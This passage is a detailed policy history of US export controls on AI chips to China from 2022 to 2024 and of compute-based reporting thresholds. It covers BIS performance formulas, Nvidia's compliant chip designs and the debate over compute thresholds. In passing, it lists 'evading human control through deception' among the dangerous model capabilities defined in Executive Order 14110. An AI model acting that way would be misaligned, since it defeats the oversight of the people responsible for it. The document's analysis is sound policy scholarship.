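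Meanwhile, Nvidia was preparing to start full production of the H100, its most powerful AI chip. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it and while China could still make only a few advanced chips of its own.

On August 2, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. China sent almost two hundred aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone within a week and fired missiles into the waters around the island. One former official told the Carnegie Endowment that the visit "enabled us to pull the trigger" on the controls. Another told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response, but that China's exercises had made steps already under way more urgent. Officials had a plan eight months before Pelosi landed, which supports the second account. Her visit may help explain why the controls came that autumn, but not why officials wanted them.

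On August 26 the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. This became public on September 1, along with similar restrictions on Nvidia's competitor AMD. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* that this partial disclosure caused confusion and weeks of criticism, because the full policy became public only with the October 7 rule.

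Japan and the Netherlands had still not agreed when the rule appeared. "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it", Estevez said that month, according to The Wire China. He called acting alone a "down payment" that would show the allies the United States was willing to bear some of the cost. Khan had warned against acting alone in his papers. The approach partly worked, since both countries agreed in January 2023 to introduce their own controls. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after the rule, on November 30, 2022.

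### "As large of a lead as possible"

Sullivan had announced the principle behind the rule three weeks before it came out, in a September 16 speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank Schmidt had set up to continue the NSCAI's work. According to the text the White House published, he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" for certain key technologies and tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most basic technologies, including the best processors and memory chips. Eighteen months earlier, the NSCAI had recommended a lead of at least two generations, the kind of target Sullivan now considered insufficient.

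Former officials gave the Carnegie Endowment a reason based on compute. They expected that large collections of older chips would soon match the computing power of advanced ones, and that China would find a way to pay for them. A weapon designed around an old chip is limited by that chip, but a company training an AI model can make up for slow chips by using more of them. If each generation doubled a chip's speed, four chips from two generations back would do the work of one new chip, though they would use more electricity and be harder to run together. A two-generation gap in chips therefore doesn't guarantee any particular gap in AI.

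Sullivan did not mention scaling laws in the speech. He listed hardware, algorithms and datasets, the three parts of Buchanan's triad, as sources of new discoveries without ranking them. He named AI as one of several computing technologies, alongside microelectronics and quantum systems, and gave biotechnology and clean energy the same importance as computing. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* later summarised him as wanting the largest possible lead in technologies "like AI", but he was referring to chips when he spoke of the lead.

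He cited Russia as evidence for export controls. He said that the sanctions of that spring had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in its military equipment, and that controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time as well as keep technology from them. Officials had borrowed the tool from the China plan to use against Russia, and its apparent success there now supported using it against China. But finding chips for missiles is different from assembling tens of thousands of chips to train a model, and the Russian case showed little about whether controls could prevent the latter.

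A public speech would understandably leave out the technical argument, particularly as officials had worked in some secrecy to keep China from learning how much they were planning. As a result, the clearest statements that the compute-centric view was the reason for the policy all come from later, when the people making them knew that AI had improved enormously.

### How sure they were

McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that some colleagues were "100% convinced" the scaling laws would hold, while he thought it only a strong possibility. Buchanan seems to have been among the more certain. He describes his view of the controls as "always maximalist" and says he would have liked to do more, faster. He remembers someone at a meeting telling him, "you've worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice".

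Sullivan had to weigh the theory against other concerns. After leaving office, he told ChinaTalk that the controls were limited partly because cutting China off completely would have invited drastic retaliation. The administration also wanted a threshold that separated chips with real security uses from ordinary commercial ones, and it needed the support of allies, companies and a government whose members held "very different views". Given these concerns, Sullivan could accept the group's advice about what to target without sharing its certainty.

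Estevez, who had spent much of his career buying equipment for the military, approached chips differently. He told The Wire China that he thought about them in terms of overmatch, the principle that American forces should always be better equipped than their opponents. To him, access to the best chips was much like having better radar. He expected AI to be useful for autonomous weapons, faster command and logistics, and he wanted to keep the American advantage in those areas. Before any major control, his office worked through a checklist: its purpose, whether it would work, whether they could enforce it, what it would cost industry, whether they needed allies and how the other side might retaliate. He describes the purpose of the chip controls as slowing China's development of AI for military uses.

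Estevez's argument requires only that chips matter for AI in the way that good equipment matters for any military technology. It doesn't depend on a formula linking compute to loss. He also says that officials never expected a huge gap between American and Chinese AI, because China had excellent engineers and plenty of money. They wanted the gap as big as they could make it, and expected the effect of the controls to fade.

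His superior, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, was closer to the Treasury's position. When officials revised the controls in 2023, her department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule. One person familiar with the debate told The Wire China that the other three agencies involved and the White House rejected this. Belief in compute mattered here because someone who thinks total computing power decides who leads in AI would see unlimited sales of a nearly equivalent chip as defeating the purpose of the rule, while someone who wants to protect a particular military advantage at an acceptable cost to business would see a reasonable compromise.

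In December 2024, Raimondo said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". The same month, she told a defence conference that she had to make sure China couldn't simply buy the restricted technology from Japan, Korea or Europe. She had backed other parts of the 2023 tightening and pushed the allies hard. Estevez thinks she meant that controls work only for a limited time and that the United States has to keep advancing while they last. His interpretation fits her record better than reading the remark as a rejection of the policy, though he used to work for her.

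Former officials recall Biden telling his staff to "use a scalpel" and keep the chip controls narrow, but four people also say that he told them to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China generally. Neither instruction requires a belief about scaling laws. A narrow ban on the most important chips could satisfy both, which may be why the plan appealed to him.

### Was the theory the "real cause"?

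Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes the historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, as saying that "the real cause" of the 2022 export controls was the NSC's conclusion that advanced chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence". In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Miller describes a campaign that began in 2018, when the United States started pressing the Netherlands not to sell EUV machines to China's leading chipmaker, SMIC. He says that in October 2022 a broad effort to keep China behind became an explicit effort to constrain its AI industry, and he attributes this change to officials' attention to the scaling laws.

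The second version is easier to defend, because much of the policy had other causes. The first Trump administration had restricted SMIC and, in 2019, required licences for sales of American technology to Huawei. The Huawei restriction failed at first because suppliers argued that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports, so the administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that his team extended this logic from denying one company all chips to denying a whole country certain types. Estevez also sees continuity between the two administrations. A Biden administration with no interest in scaling laws could plausibly have tightened controls on chipmaking equipment anyway, since it would have had the same legal tool and the same rivalry with China.

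The word "stumbled" in the title of *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* (Farrell and Newman, 2023) fits the Trump administration's actions better than the events of 2021 and 2022. Trump's officials found their most powerful tool after trying something else first. Biden's officials had a strategy paper within months and a plan by the end of their first year.

The ban on AI chips is harder to explain without the theory, but China's military modernisation nearly explains it. Officials said publicly that the controls were meant to keep China from the chips behind its military modernisation and surveillance (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025). The Pentagon worried that Chinese forces were catching up. AI chips are also useful for military work unrelated to language models. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* mentions simulations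 of hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons, and reports that China's leading nuclear weapons institute repeatedly bought American GPUs. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the administration had justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking before it even considered very powerful AI, and that this justification was entirely true.

A military planner who had never heard of Kaplan might therefore have wanted to keep the A100 out of Chinese weapons laboratories, and might even have wanted a countrywide ban, since a chip sold to a Chinese internet company can end up in a laboratory. But the natural first step would have been to blacklist the laboratories and their suppliers, a familiar measure that would have cost Nvidia much less. Stopping sales to ordinary Chinese technology companies makes more sense if their large collections of chips are themselves the concern. So does giving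 up the two-generation target, which the officials said they did because the computing power of older chips adds up.

Miller's account also depends heavily on people with a reason to remember events in a certain way, since officials who believed in scaling early now look far-sighted. Chhabra, McGuire and Sullivan all helped with the Carnegie Endowment's study, which itself warns of possible "self-aggrandizements" in its interviews. The date of the rule makes this somewhat less of a concern, because the officials banned the chips before ChatGPT made their theory popular. The NSCAI's 2021 recommendations, like the instructions the group received during the transition, had concentrated on chipmaking equipment. Officials who believed in compute added AI chips to the plan between then and October 2022, and Miller's explanation is most convincing for this addition.

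## Why did chips become the main policy lever?

A government that thinks computing power decides who leads in AI can subsidise chip factories at home, buy computing time for its universities, or pay for research into methods that need less hardware. The United States did some of this, including about $50 billion in support for chip manufacturing. Withholding chips from another country also assumes that chips are the input to AI that a government can best control. Whether that is true depends on facts about factories, trade law and the size of data centres.

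### Four tests

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* scores each input to AI on the four properties that make compute governable.

| Test | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a government see it? | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Can a government count it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Can a government withhold it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
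| Do a few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Compute is easy to see because it takes up space and uses a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields. In 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres with more than 100 megawatts of power. Satellites can find most of them, but satellite images don't show what the computers inside are doing. A determined government could also build underground at extra cost.

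Chips are also easy to count, and each has a published speed. Researchers are much harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older people and vary between fields.

Export controls depend most on whether a government can withhold a resource. Anyone who wants to run a calculation must own chips or rent them, and an owner can disconnect a renter. Capacity that one person is using is also unavailable to anyone else. By contrast, once a researcher has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and one person's use doesn't limit another's. The American government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption, and failed. Talent falls between chips and algorithms, because a government can refuse a visa but can't decently stop people from thinking, publishing or changing jobs.

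These scores are the researchers' judgments, and they appeared sixteen months after the October 2022 controls, so they can't have persuaded anyone to adopt the controls. Officials at the time had the shorter arguments that Flynn and Buchanan made in 2020. The scores are also less independent than the table's four rows suggest. Compute is easy to count and withhold partly because so few companies make advanced chips, and if China built its own complete chip industry, Washington would lose both abilities.

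A finished AI model is hard to detect and count. It is a file that its owner can publish or a hacker can steal, so chip controls can't stop a country from downloading a model that someone else has released.

### From design to factory

The supply chain for AI chips starts with design. Nvidia had more than 90% of the world market for data-centre GPUs when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* came out. Part of its strength is CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on its chips. In CSIS's October 2022 analysis, Allen explained that a customer who leaves Nvidia must also leave CUDA and solve many hard programming problems again. He cited an estimate that Nvidia made 95% of AI chip sales in China.

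A modern chip has tens of billions of transistors, far too many for engineers to arrange by hand, so they use electronic design automation software. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics lead the market for this software. All three have most of their staff in the United States, though Mentor belongs to Germany's Siemens.

Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which in 2020 had about 90% of the contract market for chips of 10 nm and below. Samsung had the rest. TSMC relies on ASML's EUV lithography machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

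Lithography is only one step in making a chip. Other machines lay down thin films, etch away the parts that the pattern marks for removal, and check for defects. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the equipment was "the foundation" of American control. He said five companies make the vast majority of the advanced machines: ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Chipmakers also rely on these companies after the sale for spare parts and for engineers who service the machines on site.

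Controlling only one of these stages could backfire. When Nvidia revealed in September 2022 that it needed licences for its best chips, critics pointed out that its lost Chinese sales would go to Chinese designers, who would finally have enough customers to improve. Allen thought this reasoning was sound for a policy that restricted only chip sales. But the October rule also restricted American software for designing AI chips, the machines for advanced manufacturing, and the components China would need to build such machines itself. The equipment limits covered factories making logic chips (the kind that do calculations) at 16 nm or better, as well as two kinds of advanced memory. SMIC had only just begun mass production at 14 nm, so the rule threatened an existing production line. The officials were trying to set China's chipmaking back as well as keep it from advancing.

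### Reaching a chip made in Taiwan

American export law traditionally covers goods that leave the United States or contain American parts. An AI chip may do neither, since a designer in Shanghai can send plans to a factory in Taiwan and have the chips shipped to Beijing. The foreign direct product rule brings this trade under American law based on how the factory made the chip.

The version for AI chips applies when three conditions are met. The chip must be made with certain American software or technology, or in a plant that has a major piece of equipment made with them. It must exceed the performance limits in the rule. The seller must also know that the chip, or a computer containing it, is going to China. The seller then needs an American licence, even if no American company is involved in the deal.

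In the Shanghai case, TSMC would use American machines to make the chip, and the chip's designer would probably have used American software, so TSMC would need permission from Washington. The rule can bind a Taiwanese company because TSMC couldn't make advanced chips for anyone without American equipment, and Allen notes that a manufacturer that ignores the rule risks losing access to that equipment.

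The first Trump administration had shown that the method worked. Its use of the rule against Huawei in 2020 forced the company's chip designer, HiSilicon, out of the market for several years. The 2022 rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published as an interim final rule, used the method in three ways. One version covered AI chips going to anyone in China, another covered goods for Chinese supercomputers, and the third covered a wider range of goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the government's export blacklist. These organisations included the National University of Defense Technology, several supercomputing centres, and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

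Foreign manufacturers can escape the rule by replacing their American tools, and applying the rule more widely gives them more reason to try. One company raised this concern during the public consultation, and BIS replied that it was watching for signs of it. McGuire considers it impossible to remove American technology from the advanced chip supply chain. That was a reasonable view in 2022, but it may not hold as manufacturers respond to the rule.

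### Why the whole country

The United States had already tried the less drastic policy of blacklisting military laboratories while leaving commercial buyers alone. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to the National University of Defense Technology. According to Allen, this ended direct sales but did not stop purchases through shell companies, and the university went on to build leading supercomputers with the banned Xeons. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to make the best commercial technology available to the armed forces, made it still harder to separate military buyers from commercial ones.

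After that failure, an official who cared only about weapons laboratories could have wanted a countrywide ban without believing in scaling. The way officials decided which chips to ban helps show whether they were also thinking about large AI models.

### The October 2022 limits

BIS needed a definition that would cover chips for training AI and leave out those for games and office computers. It gave each chip a score:

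score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The number of bits is the length of the numbers the chip works with. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers can often do 600 trillion on 8-bit ones. Multiplying the speed in trillions by the number of bits gives 4,800 in both cases, so a manufacturer can't change the score just by quoting the speed for a different number length. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. BIS would normally refuse the licence.

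Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (It also advertises twice that speed for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, but the rule excludes this.) The chip's score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the limit, and its link runs at 600 GB/s, exactly the limit. Both limits are so close to the A100's specifications that officials very likely chose them with that chip in mind.

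The link condition was meant to exempt other products. Training a large model means dividing the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. A chip in a games console works mostly alone, so it doesn't need a fast link. At the time, Allen interpreted the condition as an attempt to limit the controls to chips designed for data centres that "train and run large AI models".

But the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by changing one. *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China* (Henshall, 2023) reported that Nvidia designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, as slower versions of the A100 and H100. Nvidia mainly slowed the link between chips, which ran at 400 GB/s in both. The A800 could still do 312 trillion operations per second. The H800 matched the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and its score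 of about 15,800 was more than three times the limit.

A slower link lengthens training, though often only modestly. If chips spend a tenth of each training step exchanging data over the H100's 900 GB/s link and the rest calculating, then at the H800's 400 GB/s the exchange takes 2.25 times as long and the whole step takes about an eighth longer. Engineers can reduce the delay by having the chips calculate while they wait for data. For developers who could do this, the H800 was nearly as good as the banned H100. That was an odd result for officials who believed that the total number of operations determined how good a model would be, because their rule had not reduced the number of operations the chip could perform.

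Another part of the rule did cover total computing power. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 thousand trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 thousand trillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. An A100 can do 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 5,100 of them would reach the 64-bit threshold. A seller who knew that certain goods would go into such a machine in China needed a licence even if the goods were below the chip limits.

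The supercomputer rule was difficult to apply because it depended on what a seller "knew". During the consultation, a company pointed out that a Chinese customer could buy a smaller computer and quietly enlarge it later with parts from elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that sellers should examine the information they came across in the normal course of business, and that it didn't expect a signed statement from every computer user in China. BIS had expected the chip limits to produce 1,600 extra licence applications a year and the supercomputer rule to produce five.

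### October 2023: counting silicon

A year later BIS replaced the link condition with two measures. Total processing performance is the earlier score under a new name, with clearer instructions for calculating it. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern transistors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop Chinese buyers from getting around the limit with "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If Nvidia had cut the A100 design in half, each half would have scored 2,496, well below 4,800, and two of them would have done the work of one A100. But each half would also have had only half of the A100's area of 826 square millimetres, so its density would have stayed the same, at about 6.0.

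The new rule sorted data-centre chips into two groups:

- BIS would normally refuse a licence for China if a chip scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- The seller had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to object, if a chip scored from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The density limit of 5.92 is again just below the A100's figure. The floor of 1,600 leaves out small chips, such as those in phones, which can be dense without being powerful. BIS also exempted chips scoring below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centres.

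| Chip | Score | Link (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free to sell | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Free to sell | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

The change brought the rule closer to the theory behind it. Officials feared that many weaker chips would add up to as much computing power as a few advanced ones, and density addresses this by measuring how much computing power a buyer gets from a given area of advanced silicon. A manufacturer can still lower a chip's density by making it bigger or switching off part of it, but then it needs more costly silicon to supply the same computing power.

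BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, after reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Chinese companies could still rent banned chips in someone else's data centre, and BIS only asked for public comments on what to do about it. McGuire said in 2026 that a Chinese developer could still legally train a whole model on an American company's cloud service. He thought there had once been a case for allowing this, since an American provider can switch a customer off, but now considered it a serious gap. Remote use is harder to block than physical access because a customer can rent chips online under another name.

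### The H20 and the limits on memory

Nvidia answered the 2023 rule with the H20. It has the same area of silicon as the H100, 814 square millimetres, but does only 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% as many. Its score of 2,368 is just below 2,400, the threshold at which a seller would have had to notify BIS. Chips with scores between 1,600 and 2,400 required notice only if their density was at least 3.2, and the H20's was 2.9, so it required no notice. Because the rule no longer included the link condition, Nvidia could also give the H20 the full 900 GB/s link that the H800 had lacked.

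The rule kept the H20's arithmetic weak, as intended, but the chip was still faster than the H100 at generating an answer for a single user. A model has to read its parameters from memory to produce each token, so memory speed can limit a chip more than arithmetic does. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, enough to produce about 57 tokens per second, while the H100 reads 3,350, enough for about 48. At two operations per parameter, 57 tokens per second require around 8 trillion operations per second, less than 3% of what the H20 can do with 8-bit numbers.

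The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once to produce a token for each user, and arithmetic speed becomes the limit again. The H20 remained far behind for training. The officials had thought about compute mainly as operations, which is how the scaling laws measure it. This measure works well for training but misses part of what makes a chip useful for inference.

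McGuire later called the failure to control the H20 "an oversight". The Biden administration never imposed controls on the chip. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July.

In December 2024 BIS turned to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the component that makes such fast reading possible. Manufacturers stack memory chips on top of each other and place the stack right beside the processor. Only three companies produce HBM in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The new limit required a licence for any stack faster than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its area, which covered every kind of HBM then in production. BIS again used the foreign direct product rule, so the limit also applied to the Korean companies.

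The limit applied only to memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still sell the H20, which came packaged with 96 gigabytes of HBM. The rule mainly affected Chinese companies such as Huawei, which needed foreign memory for processors they designed themselves. It added another restriction on Chinese chipmaking, but it came more than two years after the restrictions on manufacturing equipment, which left Chinese buyers that long to stockpile memory.

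Buchanan told ChinaTalk that with another chance the administration would probably have been "more aggressive earlier" on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). He also said it would have used the 2023 density measure in 2022, which would have kept the A800 and H800 out of China from the start. He described a tougher option for manufacturing equipment, which was to impose a general ban through the foreign direct product rule instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese. He still thought the idea behind the policy had held up well.

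His regrets are about speed and technical detail, and he wanted stricter controls throughout. But they show a drawback of numerical limits. A precise limit gave BIS a clear rule, but it also let Nvidia know exactly what it could sell. Buchanan thought the best objection to the controls was that the government lacked the staff to enforce them, which requires checking where chips go, though he never heard this objection at the time. He didn't consider it a reason not to act, since the government could hire more people, but he agreed that BIS was short of money.

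### The reasons on paper

The 2022 rule gives the official reasons as they stood before ChatGPT was released. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had considered how advanced chips and supercomputers enabled "military modernization, including the development of weapons of mass destruction", and "human rights abuses". It listed uses such as designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, planning military operations, jamming radar and watching citizens. It described AI throughout as a way to do these things better. The statement of reasons mentions China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but not language models or the growth in compute for training them.

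By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security was citing large models as a reason for chip controls. It feared that "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", meaning general-purpose models with both civilian and military uses, would help China design weapons and make faster military decisions. It said it had widened the limits because some chips outside the 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The concern had shifted from China using chips for military calculations, as in the earlier document, to China using them to train models that would help with military work. Neither document mentions AGI in its statement of reasons.

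When the 2023 rule came out, Commerce Secretary Raimondo told reporters that "the goal is the same goal that it's always been", according to Henshall. She described that goal as limiting China's access to chips that could lead to "breakthroughs in artificial intelligence" and to computers critical for military uses. Her summary fits the 2023 text better than the 2022 text.

One explanation is that officials cared mostly about weapons in 2022 and became interested in large models when everyone else did. Another is that they already believed in scaling but gave the reasons that would be easiest to defend. Export law requires a national security concern, and a nuclear weapons laboratory is a much more obvious one than evidence that models improve with more compute. Buchanan's account fits the second explanation, but he gave it after the controls were introduced.

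The numbers in the 2022 rule are better evidence than either text, because officials chose them before ChatGPT came out. Simulations of nuclear explosions typically need precise 64-bit arithmetic, which the supercomputer definition measures. On 64-bit numbers the A100 scores only 19.5 × 64 = 1,248, about a quarter of the limit. It exceeded the limit because BIS gave full credit for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which is too imprecise for most such simulations but good enough for training neural networks, so whoever chose that score was thinking about AI. The score alone doesn't show that they were thinking about large models, since police face-recognition systems use the same kind of arithmetic. But the rule also required a fast link between chips, which makes large models a more likely concern, because training one takes thousands of chips and training a face-recognition system rarely does.

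## How did computing power become a measure in wider AI policy?

The chip rules for China restricted processors based on their computing power. On October 30, 2023, less than two weeks after BIS announced the second set of these rules, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which applied a measure of computing power to AI models, including those American companies trained in the United States. By the time he left office, his administration had also used compute to decide which models companies could send abroad and how many AI chips most countries could buy.

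### Reports above 10^26 operations

The order required the Commerce Department to collect information from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", which the text in the Federal Register (2023) defines by its abilities. Such a model must be useful for many purposes and perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

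Developers had to report any training they had planned or begun, who held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model.

But a company can't know before training whether its model will have any of these abilities. The order therefore set technical conditions, which applied until Commerce wrote its own. They covered:

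- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster of computers in one data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second.

The limit for models trained on biological data was a thousandth of the general one, so GPT-3 would have exceeded it if its training data had been DNA sequences instead of text.

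An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so about 100,000 of them would reach the cluster limit. Each chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough. The order didn't specify the bit length of the operations to count, although BIS had designed its chip score a year earlier to remove this ambiguity.

A cluster at the limit, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real training runs usually achieve less than half the maximum speed, so a month is more realistic. By asking about clusters, the government could learn who was able to train a reportable model quickly, even if they hadn't started one.

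The order also required Commerce to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who used more than 10^26 operations to train a model on clusters of this size. The reports would not have stopped Chinese developers from renting chips they couldn't buy, but officials would have known about the largest cases.

### From operations to danger

The reasoning behind a limit of this kind is that more operations give a model a lower loss, a lower loss brings new abilities, and some of those abilities are dangerous. The scaling laws support only the first step. No such limit could have separated Chinchilla from Gopher, a weaker model that used the same compute. A fixed limit also depends on 10^26 operations producing roughly the same abilities in a few years as they do today.

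Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the language model company Cohere, called the existing limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed out that nobody had publicly justified choosing 10^26 over a higher or lower number, and that no model then in use exceeded it. The government was therefore guarding against dangers it expected from future models, while models already in use could spread disinformation or leak private data without coming near the limit.

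Her main evidence was that small models had improved rapidly. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion.

That comparison exaggerates how much compute the newer model saved. Meta trained Llama-3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. So the better model had less than a twentieth of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. That difference still supports Hooker's argument, because a compute limit that covered Falcon could have not applied to Llama.

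Hooker also argued that the number of operations used in training leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A developer can have a finished model reason step by step, generate several answers and pick the best, or look things up in a database. She cited an estimate that such methods can bring gains of 5 to 20 times. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, which takes far less compute than the large model needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists inference and distillation among the ways dangerous abilities can appear below a compute limit, and adds that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally.

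The biological limit also had problems. By mid-2024 a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it sixfold, and Hooker saw no sign that it was much more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower limit by keeping biological sequences to just under half of the training data. She proposed combining other measures of risk with a limit that would change each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models.

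Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, published the fullest defence in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted many of the weaknesses and called compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks", but they thought Hooker had misunderstood what a compute limit is for. In their view, it should work as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination, and the results should determine what precautions the developer has to take.

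Regulators need a way to choose which models to examine. Developers can estimate training compute in advance at little cost, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. Tests for dangerous abilities require a finished model, and the number of users is unknown until release. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high limit spares small developers. Heim and Koessler note that the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer who miscounts by a factor of two crosses the limit six months early or late.

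Their answer on improvements after training is less convincing. They cite the same estimate of 5 to 20 times, but recommend leaving the compute for these improvements out of the total, partly because it is usually so small. Including it would hardly change the total, but Hooker's complaint is that a large gain in ability barely changes a count of operations.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a better argument for the limit. The leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so a new danger will probably appear first in one of them. Hooker's examples don't contradict this, because they show small models overtaking older large models while the best models of the day were still large. A compute limit is a reasonable way to find the first model with a dangerous ability but a poor way to find all the later ones, because developers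 learn to produce the same ability with less compute.

A mistaken reporting requirement does little harm, because the developer of a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations only has to fill in forms and share test results. A regulator can also change the threshold, although Heim and Koessler point out that the right direction isn't obvious. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, while evidence that models above it are harmless, or the arrival of many small companies with models above it, is a reason to raise it.

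President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his own order of June 2026 tells agencies to decide whether a model needs attention by using classified tests of its cyber abilities rather than a count of operations. Companies can also volunteer to let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The tests measure one danger much more directly than compute does, but agencies can run them only after the developer has trained the model.

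### October 2024: chips, power and speed

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed the first National Security Memorandum on AI, and Sullivan presented it in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. In his 2022 speech on the principle behind the chip controls, Sullivan had named AI as one of several computing technologies. In 2024 he said that advanced AI "requires large volumes of advanced chips", and that the controls limited competitors' access to the chips needed "to train and use frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable systems at a given date.

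The memorandum directed security agencies to protect the supply chain for those chips and ranked threats to the American AI industry as a top intelligence priority. According to CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, it also directed the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to attract people who could design and make chips, and restated the case for giving computing time to organisations that couldn't afford it.

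Electricity had also become part of the argument. Sullivan warned that the United States risked falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. One gigawatt can run about 800,000 H100 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. Biden acted on the same premise in January 2025, when he issued an order to speed up the building of AI data centres and their power supplies.

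Sullivan used proteins to show how fast AI was moving. By 2018, scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, mostly by slow laboratory work. By 2022, Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. Sullivan said an AI application for intelligence or military work might look fundamentally different six weeks later.

Sullivan was much less definite about where this was heading. Some of the experts he had met expected exponential growth in AI's abilities that could transform the world "well within this decade". Others thought progress had reached a plateau or soon would, and that the hard work of applying existing systems would matter most. He didn't choose between these views. He said he had to prepare the government for the whole range of possibilities, and called the degree of uncertainty "unprecedented". Unlike his colleagues' later recollections,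 these words date from his time in office.

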